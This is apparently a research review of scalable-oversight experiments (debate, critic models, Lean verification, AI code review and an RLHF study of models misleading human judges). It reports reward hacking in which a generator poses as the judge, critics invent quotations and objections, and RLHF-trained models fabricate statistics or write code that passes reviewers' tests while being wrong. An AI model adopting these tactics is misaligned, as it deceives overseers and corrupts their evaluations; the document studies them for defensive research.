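In 2024 Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael of New York University trained debaters on QuALITY, with the story hidden from the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes how a small model, Llama 3 8B, first learned to imitate transcripts of earlier QuALITY debates and then debated itself. Whenever the side in training spoke, it wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. Each side spoke twice, so this produced four endings. At each ending the judge gave a probability for each answer, and the model learned to prefer speeches that made the judge more confident in its side. The model was never told which answer was right. The team trained consultants in a similar way, without an opponent.

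The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo. Before any special training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. The team therefore first trained it on people's verdicts from earlier experiments.

After self-play, the debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version trained only by imitation, and the judge was four percentage points more accurate. Training also made consultants more persuasive. The judge sided with them about half the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

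The table gives the judge's accuracy under four protocols. The harder questions are the one-third of questions on which the debater would have chosen to defend the wrong answer before self-play.

| Protocol | All questions | Easier two-thirds | Harder third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assigned consultant | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two opposed consultants, judged separately | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Two opposed consultants, judged together | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
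| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat a single consultant by nine points, but most of that gap closed when the judge read one consultant for each answer. These consultants never saw each other's arguments, so they could not rebut them. Debates with one speech per side, which also left no room for rebuttal, were as easy to judge as longer ones. Rebuttals therefore seem to have contributed little, as in most earlier experiments.

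Training with an opponent changed what the models learned. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than untrained ones. Trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, although this trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in their second speech were repeated from their first. Arnesen and colleagues then tested the models with a different judge, GPT-4o. The debaters that had persuaded the original judge most often also tended to persuade the new one (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51, apparently because they had learned tricks that worked on one particular judge.

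Quoting more of the story helps a judge who can't see it. On a mathematics problem, the judge already has the text, so debaters would have to improve in some other way.

### A generator and a critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported on training with problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. They hid no source text from the judge, so the experiment tested a capability gap. Each round went as follows:

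1. A generator reasons in private, then writes a solution ending in a final answer.
2. A critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A smaller model, the judge, reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times. If it accepts the answer six times, the generator scores 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
4. Training adjusts the shared model in both roles towards whatever scored higher. The judge stays frozen, meaning that it never learns.

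The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model in training, a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that level and soon passed it. In debate training, the team used the correct answers only to measure progress. For comparison, they also trained one generator without a critic and another with rewards based on the answer key.

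Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. On problems held back from training, the peaks were 72.63% without a critic, 74.74% with one and 77.30% with the answer key. The critic therefore recovered this share of the gap between an unaided judge and the answer key:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45%

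The 45% is imprecise because the answer-key result comes from a single run. If training with the answer key really peaked at 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the same two points would be about two-thirds of the gap. In practice, the stability matters more than the two points, because a developer with no answer key couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked. If they trained without a critic, they wouldn't know when to stop.

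### Measuring the judge

To see whether the judge was losing its grip, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It compares the judge's verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP counts the right answers the judge accepts, and TN counts the wrong answers it rejects. FP counts the wrong answers it accepts, and FN counts the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0.

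If 75 of 100 solutions are right, a careful judge might accept 65 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, giving an accuracy of 80% and a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.47. A judge that the generator has learned to fool might accept 74 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy would still be 75%, but its MCC would be only 0.08, because it accepts nearly everything. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking. MCC fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one.

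### What training rewarded

The transcripts show that, when there was no critic, the generator learned to fool the judge by inserting comments in which it posed as the judge or as a critic. By 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of solutions, and by 60% in almost all of them. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. A test that only gave the model instructions, without training it, would probably have missed this, since the habit developed over thousands of rewarded attempts.

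The generator did not pick up these habits when the game included a critic, though it still took mathematical shortcuts. The critic learned to point out steps that the generator had skipped, which often convinced the judge. It also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but these objections seldom won a majority of the judge's votes.

The team had told the critic to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but later it almost never conceded, because it was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution. A critic told instead to give the strongest evidence against every solution ended up behaving the same way.

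Training also overrode an instruction to give wrong answers. At first the generator complied, and sometimes wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. By the end of training, it solved problems normally and had reached a similar peak accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a model that had learned to mislead in earlier training might be much harder to correct.

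Two techniques resembling those of the novel-summarising project failed. In the first, the judge chose the better of two solutions, as labelers had chosen between summaries, and the generator learned to exploit the judge even faster. In the second, the generator had to write short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time, and accuracy peaked lower and fell sooner. The team suspects that this format left the generator less capacity for the mathematics. The experiments were small, but they suggest that breaking work into pieces does not by itself stop a model from learning to exploit its judge.

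In another experiment, the team used the answer key to train a critic. The critic became fairly good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. A critic can therefore be more accurate than the judge and still have difficulty convincing it. In this case, the judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn much from them.

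### The word limit

The critic writes second, so it can tailor its critique to the solution, while the generator has to write a solution that will survive any critique. In early trials, the critic could write as much as it liked. Its critiques grew much longer, the judge favoured the longer text, and the critic won on almost every problem. The generator's accuracy collapsed, presumably because right and wrong answers earned much the same reward.

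Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over, restored the balance. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will by default teach the critic to exploit the judge unless there is a restriction like this. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

Even short critiques were not always honest. The critic used bold type and capital letters and claimed to have found catastrophic flaws. When the team weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words, the critic routinely invented quotations. The quotation checker from the story experiments would have caught these, since the problem and the solution are both fixed texts.

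The DeepMind team accepts that the critic may lie, comparing it to a defence attorney who must argue a case whether or not it is true. That is reasonable if only the generator's first answer will be used. But a good result for the generator is no evidence that the critic would be a trustworthy adviser.

### Results that seem to disagree

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a concurrent experiment by Wells and others (2026), who also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The generator's accuracy also rose in that experiment, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse as training went on.

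The choice of problems may explain part of the difference, because Wells and others used an easier set that their starting model could already largely solve and judge correctly. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team restricted the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, to leave it room to improve. If a model makes few real errors, a critic gains little by looking for them and more by inventing some. The word limit probably matters at least as much, since DeepMind's own critic behaved just as badly without one.

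Accuracy rose in one experiment despite a misbehaving critic but collapsed in DeepMind's early trials. The outcome depends on whether the judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If spurious objections reduce its acceptance rate to 40% for right answers and 10% for wrong ones (invented figures), right answers are still rewarded four times as often. If it accepts 1% of both, the generator can't learn from its verdicts to produce right answers.

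Arcadia Alignment's experiments raise a different doubt, about whether the critic needs training. To approximate training with less compute, the group had the judge select among outputs. Adding a critic helped, but selecting the most damaging of ten critiques barely changed the accuracy of the chosen solutions, so an untrained critic seemed to be enough. In DeepMind's preliminary trials, by contrast, a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and the team concluded that the two roles must be trained together.

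The results probably conflict because selection is a much weaker process than training. Selection can only choose among solutions the original model would write anyway, and it treats each question separately, so it can't build up a trick that works on every question, such as posing as the judge. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit. DeepMind's results suggest that such tricks are easy to learn. When the team trained on a fifth of the problems, skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did, perhaps because the judge makes similar mistakes everywhere. A generator that keeps finding such mistakes could become too strong for a frozen critic. Neither side's evidence is strong, though, since Arcadia Alignment used few questions and DeepMind barely describes its trials with frozen critics.

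### Proofs that a program checks

In one of Arcadia Alignment's tasks, the judge, a language model, read proofs written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and guessed whether Lean would accept them. Outside an experiment, a developer could run Lean instead. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as a remedy for a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where nobody can personally check every result they rely on.

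On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading a line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half to get through it. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, on four grounds:

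- The formal statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement, as two independent tools confirmed.
- Several separately written checkers accept the proof.

Only the first of these requires mathematical judgment, and it concerns a short statement, not the 17 million lines. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof.

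A separate check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) confirmed that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The check matters because a Lean file can introduce an unproved assumption as an extra axiom and still compile. It established that the theorem was true before mathematicians had a full account of why. Rubinstein has also been writing an explanation of the proof for human readers. The second draft, dated 22 November, ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

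Proof checkers have flaws too. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, and some people wondered whether an AI might exploit one instead of writing the proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) calls this concern theoretical, having seen no AI try it without being asked. But a model whose training reward came from a faulty checker would have the same incentive to exploit it as DeepMind's generator had to fool its judge.

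Several independent checkers make that much harder, because a false proof would have to get past all of them. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. Compiler bugs could still cause errors in con-leche, so a second version in another programming language guards against those.

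These precautions are not yet routine. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-written code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that in many of these cases nobody had yet run those tests systematically.

Stories have nothing like this. The quotation checker can confirm that a line appears in the text, but no set of rules can derive what Russell fears most from the story's lines. QuALITY's answer key is based on readers' votes instead. Translating the story into formal statements and letting a program draw the conclusion wouldn't settle the question. A translator who wrote down that Russell fears loneliness more than madness would already have answered it, and a reader who disagreed would reject the translation.

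## Written critiques, from short summaries to code

Lean can check a proof automatically, but most work has no such checker, so people have to look for mistakes. OpenAI researchers tested whether written critiques help people find them, in short texts in 2022 and in code in 2024.

### Flaws in short summaries

For the 2022 experiment, Saunders and colleagues had people write questions about more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia pages and web articles. Each question asked for a summary of one aspect of the text, such as a story's setting. The team trained a model to write and criticise these summaries. It learned by imitating people, without reinforcement learning.

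In the main test, labelers received a text of about 2,000 to 4,000 tokens with a summary of it, and listed every flaw they could find in the summary. Some also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt or ignore. The summaries came from the model, a person writing honestly, or the same person hiding a flaw.

Labelers with critiques listed about 50% more flaws in about the same time. They might only have been accepting bad objections, so the people who wrote the misleading summaries also recorded the flaw they had planted. Labelers found that flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without, each with a standard error of five points. Saunders and colleagues describe this as 50% more often, although 45% is about two-thirds more than 27%. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the objections valid when labelers had critiques and 73% when they didn't,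 so the extra objections were about as sound as the others.

Most of the extra flaws were minor, and labelers still missed more than half of the planted ones. It is also unclear whether they reached better overall verdicts. In another trial, labelers chose the better of two summaries, and the team treated the pooled choice of five unassisted people as the correct answer. Human-written critiques made a single labeler more accurate, but model-written critiques made only a small difference that could have been due to chance.

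Saunders and colleagues did not report separate results for stories and articles. Their paper prints ten random examples, four of them about stories. In all four, the labeler without critiques noticed the planted flaw at least in part. In one, the summary said that soldiers had taken a girl's mother, when they had taken her father. Critiques made a clearer difference in the non-fiction examples. One summary falsely said that Azerbaijan's interior ministry prevents crimes by judges, and only the labeler with critiques caught it. These examples are only weak evidence, because the team drew them from cases in which labelers had used the critiques. The full data are public, so anyone could sort the texts by type and calculate the difference.

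### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to say why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities of the same model by how much each could improve its answers:

- **Generator (G):** the quality of a single answer.
- **Discriminator (D):** the quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one it rates less likely to be flawed.
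- **Critic (C):** the quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, and a person keeps the answer with the less serious valid criticism.

Suppose 60% of single answers are sound, and that this share rises to 70% with the discriminator and 66% with the critic. The gap between discriminator and critic, D − C, is then four percentage points. A positive gap suggests that the model detects flaws it can't explain to a person.

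The team measured the gap on summaries and on four artificial tasks, where a program checked the critiques instead of a person.

| Task | What the critique had to state | D − C |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise one aspect of a text | Any flaw | Positive |
| 3-SAT: choose true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds | A condition that the answer breaks | Positive |
| Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
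| Put words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | Negative |
| Answer reading-comprehension questions | A wrong answer and the right one | Negative |

Discriminators and critics both improved on single answers, except where the model couldn't do the task at all. On summaries, D − C stayed about the same as models grew, so larger models were no closer to explaining everything they recognised. The negative gaps are partly an artefact, because the checking program gave the critic full credit when it happened to guess a wrong digit correctly, whereas nothing corrected the discriminator's guesses.

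A logic task fell on the same side of the gap as the summaries, and a reading task fell on the same side as addition, so the gap doesn't separate stories from technical work. The form of the critique may matter more, since a wrong digit is easier to describe than a poor summary of a character.

The person checking the critiques also contributed. When the team replaced that person's judgment with the model's own estimate of a critique's helpfulness, the estimate was worse than the discriminator at telling honest summaries from misleading ones.

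### Critics for code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used a model to critique Python code written by ChatGPT, rather than summaries. They trained this critic, CriticGPT, from a GPT-4 model using RLHF on contractors' ratings of critiques.

"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" tested its critic on inserted bugs and natural ones. For the inserted bugs, contractors added subtle errors to ChatGPT's answers and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. They were also asked to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. These bugs were more serious and harder to find than the natural ones, but people may not make the same mistakes as a model. The natural bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes that a human rater had already noticed, so they were realistic but easier to find. Neither set includes a model's own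 mistakes that every reviewer had missed, which are the ones that matter most for oversight.

The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time on natural bugs. The models also caught far more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the software library. They add that better human reviewers surely exist.

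CriticGPT also invented more bugs than people did and raised more trivial objections. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The team controlled this trade-off by generating 28 critiques of each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

r + λh

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ is a setting. Raising λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and invent more false ones. The team did not know which setting would be best for training.

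Contractors working with CriticGPT did better on this trade-off. They started from its comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Together they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. Raters preferred their critiques to those of unaided people 60% of the time, about as often as they preferred CriticGPT's own. The contractors mainly filtered the comments, often deleting them but less often adding any. The labelers in the summary experiment had used critiques in a similar way, editing only 15% of the ones they adopted.

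The team also trained discriminators to recognise code with an inserted bug. In the 10% of cases where the best discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. On summaries, the discriminator had done better than the critic, so how the two compared again depended on the task.

As with summaries, it was harder to show that critiques improved the final choice. In one experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a competitive programming problem passed its tests, without running any code. Critiques from an early critic did not help them significantly. The team had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, while the critic had only one attempt at critiquing each. A stronger critic might have helped, as single critiques did in some later debate experiments on code. But a longer list of flaws is useful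 in training only if it changes people's ratings or choices.

### From code to other work

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques rated only 6% that poorly.

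This is the most direct evidence in the critique and debate experiments that oversight skill can carry over from a technical domain to other work. Here, a critic trained on code was used on other tasks without further training, whereas most comparisons between domains test the same protocol separately in each.

The result has three weaknesses. First, the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, so some of the difference reflects its skill at selecting bad answers, not how well its explanations helped people see the problems. Second, there was no answer key, so a person persuaded by a false critique would count as a success. Third, CriticGPT was built on a general model, and its reward model was also trained on ratings of ordinary ChatGPT answers, so it wasn't purely a code critic. Without results for a critic that had no practice on code, nobody can tell how much CriticGPT's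 practice on code contributed.

### Flaws marked by experts

For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected long solutions in which experts had marked the errors. The subjects include medicine, law, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers asked language models whether each solution or sentence was flawed and, if so, what was wrong with it. A Claude model decided whether that explanation matched the expert's. The table gives the best model's results beside those of experts who attempted the same task. The first two columns give F1 scores for detecting sound work.

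| Material | Sound or flawed? Model | Experts | Flaw named correctly: model | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Sentences about surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Sentences about US law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about Python programs | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Python arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasons | not tested | not tested | 40% | 26% |

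The expert figures aren't directly comparable between rows. For example, a single clinician judged the medical answers, while the surgery figure is a majority vote of three. The last row shows a problem for anyone who relies on critiques. Each argument in that row had the right verdict on whether a program worked but a wrong reason for it, and both models and experts usually failed to explain what was wrong with the reason. A judge who marks only the verdict would reward a critic who made these arguments. Some of the failures may reflect ambiguity, since the experts often disagreed.

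The collection contains no fiction. The closest equivalent is *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), which tested whether models could find plot holes in short stories. Most models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, struggled, and did worse on longer stories. Giving reasoning models more time to think didn't help. Those models are now old, but the effect of length makes sense because a plot hole is a conflict between events that may be many pages apart.

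### AI reviewers in daily use

By 2025 OpenAI was using a successor to CriticGPT on all of its own code changes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that it can search the whole codebase and run programs, while CriticGPT saw only short pieces of code. They chose to report fewer bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop reading a noisy reviewer. In their view, the expected value of a comment is

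pS − V − (1 − p)F

where p is the chance that the comment is correct, S is the cost it saves if so, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the damage from a false alarm.

Developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for code written entirely by the company's Codex model and 53% for code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on AI-written code. But when they limited its thinking, it missed known bugs more often in Codex's code than in people's. The same underlying model writes Codex's code and reviews it, so the team watches for signs that it is learning to write code that escapes its own review.

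Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's engineers marked fewer than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. The true share could be higher, because engineers can ignore a wrong comment without marking it. A code change is also imperfect evidence that a comment was right. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that a developer can apply an edit or close a discussion without repairing the fault. It therefore treats figures such as the 73.8% of automated comments resolved at the company Beko as records of workflow that need further checks before they count as evidence of repair.

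Results from public software projects are much less favorable to AI reviewers. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found a similar difference even among comments it classed as valid. About 60% of the human comments led to changes, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool. The companies may get better results because their tools are better or because their developers take the comments more seriously.

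None of these rates measures how many bugs the reviewers miss. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% of developers said AI review comments were incomplete at least half the time.

### When a critique is easy to check

Critiques save work only if checking one is easier than finding the flaw. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested a version of this claim on 32 graduates with multiple-choice exam questions. Some answered a question alone, some first read two people's answers, and some also read two critiques of those answers. The table gives their accuracy and average time.

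| Questions | Alone | With two answers | With two critiques as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese reading | 71.6%, 17.8 min | 78.7%, 13.9 min | 84.4%, 10.3 min |
| English reading | 49.1%, 18.4 min | 58.1%, 17.0 min | 60.9%, 15.8 min |
| School mathematics | 66.3%, 14.6 min | 82.5%, 14.6 min | 90.6%, 15.5 min |

On the reading questions, people with critiques were faster and more accurate. In mathematics they were more accurate but no faster, perhaps because they still had to work through the calculation. Pooling several people's work explains only part of the improvement. In mathematics, a majority vote of five independent answers was right 81.8% of the time, below the 90.6% reached with critiques. Nobody in this experiment was trying to mislead. When an AI stronger than the participants wrote the mathematics answers and critiques, people scored 68.8% with its answers, 70.3% when they also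 saw its critiques, and 65.6% with a further layer of critiques.

With a story, a critique is easy to check when it cites a particular line, as the one about Minecraft did. It is harder to check when it depends on something being absent from the story. One critique from Saunders and colleagues' model was that nothing in the story suggested a woman was holding on to her anger. To check this, a reader has to read the whole story and decide what would count as anger.

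Critiques of code are easiest to check when they give an input that makes the program fail. In one of McAleese and colleagues' examples, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", so it tested whether the file's address began with those characters. CriticGPT's critique was that a folder with a similar name would also pass. Even someone who can't program can see that "/safedir-old/salaries.txt" begins with "/safedir".

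Other bugs depend on code elsewhere in a large system, or on what its owner intended. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz said that even experienced engineers found it hard to judge review comments on code they didn't maintain. On familiar code, Trębacz had several times thought a comment was wrong and discovered only after an hour's work that it was right.

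False critiques can take longer to check than true ones. One failing input proves that a program has a bug, but one successful run doesn't disprove a vague warning that the program may be insecure. There is less to check with a short story, which a reader can finish in minutes. But people who had the full text of Reddit stories still accepted GPT-4's false criticisms of 15 sound summaries.

The longer a critique takes to check, the more accurate the critic must be. Suppose that a correct comment saves five hours and a false alarm wastes one hour beyond the time spent checking it. If each check takes an hour, Trębacz and colleagues' formula gives an average net saving of 5p − 1 − (1 − p) hours per comment, where p is the probability that the comment is correct. The saving is positive only if the critic is right more than a third of the time. If a check takes five minutes, that threshold falls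 to about 18%.

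## Training on human approval, tested on stories and on code

When a model is trained on human approval, each mistaken approval rewards whatever made the error hard to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a model better at getting its mistakes approved. They used the same design, with human judges, for QuALITY questions and programming problems, which allows a rare direct comparison of the two domains.

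### One design, two domains

The design involves three rewards:

- **True correctness** is what the developer wants. An answer is correct if it matches QuALITY's key, and a program is correct if it passes every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).
- **The human rating** is the verdict of a person with limited time.
- **The training reward** is a cheap automatic substitute for the human rating. The model trains only on this one.

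If the training reward has the same weaknesses as human judges, a model that learns to exploit the reward may also fool people, even though it was never trained on their verdicts.

For QuALITY, the team tried two reward models. One was task-specific, trained on human verdicts from Khan and colleagues' experiments. The other was general, trained on 38,716 preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. For code, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Programmers in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the team rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts and 0.49 between true correctness and human verdicts.

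The models were small, with about seven billion parameters each. A version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice, while a version of DeepSeek Coder wrote Python programs. Both were first trained to imitate human work and then trained with RLHF.

Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers. They had three minutes for each, with the passage in front of them. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write their own tests and run the code. No judge knew whether the work came from the model before or after RLHF.

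### More approval, but not more correct answers

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but judges approved their outputs more often. The table gives the results before and after training. False positives are the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' errors | False positives |
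|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random. Readers still used their full three minutes after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators had not become careless. Nine of the ten programmers and roughly three-quarters of the readers made more errors after training. The result for programmers was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049) because there were so few of them.

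Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for answers that were actually correct. Those models did become more accurate, and false positives rose much less. This suggests that the substitute rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

### How the models misled people

Before RLHF, the QuALITY model often revealed its errors by starting to argue for one answer and ending with the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented or selective evidence was more convincing. On a question about a non-fiction text on open-access publishing, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree.

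In code, the trained model's wrong programs often passed the simple tests that reviewers wrote. They contained fewer of the common mistakes that reviewers look for first. They were also more tangled and had fewer separate functions, so reviewers who couldn't follow the logic relied on their tests. One program passed every test its reviewer tried but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but it was easier to read and failed the reviewer's first test.

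For both stories and code, training weakened the checks that judges depended on, but the remedies would differ. A quotation checker would catch invented evidence about a story, but not evidence chosen selectively. Code reviewers need more tests and harder ones.

The team also tried to detect the bad programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Researchers had built such a probe for a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appears. That probe ranked a random bad output above a random good one 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the model trained by RLHF, it did no better than chance, even after the team adapted it. A sleeper agent's flaws accompany a trigger, which probably leaves a clear trace inside the network, whereas a model that writes bad programs because they used to earn rewards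 may have no internal sign that anything is wrong.

### Which domain was worse?

False positives rose by 24.1 points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on code. It would be easy to conclude that people are easier to mislead about stories. But the starting rates also differed, and in proportion the increases are almost identical:

QuALITY: 65.1 / 41.0 ≈ 1.59

Code: 47.9 / 29.6 ≈ 1.62

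The conditions also differed between the two domains. An average QuALITY passage had about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read. Readers had three minutes, so they could check only parts of it, which is close to an information gap. The programmers could read the whole program and run it, but had difficulty working out what it did. The reward for QuALITY came from a network that imitated human verdicts or preferences, while the reward for code came from two tests. The judges had different skills and pay, and the team did not vary their ability within either domain. The results therefore can't be used to rank the domains. At most, they show that the same problem can arise in both, and critics have questioned the QuALITY part of the experiment.

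### A bug or a design choice?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) planned to extend the experiment but ended up criticising it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They first reproduced the training result on QuALITY with the general reward, in which the reward rises and accuracy falls slightly. They then noticed that their trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

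A likely reason is in the original code. The reward model was given the question, the answers and the argument, but never the passage, and the model in training received only about the first 480 tokens of the passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether those tokens were enough to settle each question, and for 86% to 88% of questions they were not. The model in training usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so the only way to earn more reward was to sound convincing.

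A table in the original paper's appendix leaves the passage out of the reward model's inputs. It also leaves the passage out of the inputs of the model in training, which did see part of it, so a reader could easily take the first omission for shorthand.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole passage. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased.

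Because the critics had changed several things at once, they ran a further test with the new model and prompts but the old, shortened inputs. Accuracy hardly improved, so the missing text mattered, but accuracy also did not fall as the reward rose. The model or the prompts must therefore have contributed to the original reward hacking, although the critics state elsewhere that the missing text was entirely responsible. They tested only the general reward and did not repeat the part with human judges.

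The original team replied that the flaws were part of the design, meant to simulate imperfect supervision, and that they had not prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive. They argued that people with limited time can't check a long article either, and that judges in earlier debate experiments had not seen the story. They added that popular training software often shortens inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They still call the deception unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

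The comparison with debate is weak, because Khan and colleagues' judges had verified quotations and, in debates, an opponent to point out lies. The reward model also had less information than the people it stood in for, because the people who judged the finished model on QuALITY had the passage. A developer can reasonably study what happens under those conditions, but the paper presented its training as standard practice.

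The criticism of the code experiment is milder. The model saw a shortened description for about a third of the problems and could write at most 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. But the reward came from running the program, so correct programs could earn it. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect on code. The code result is now the stronger of the two, although it comes from only ten judges.

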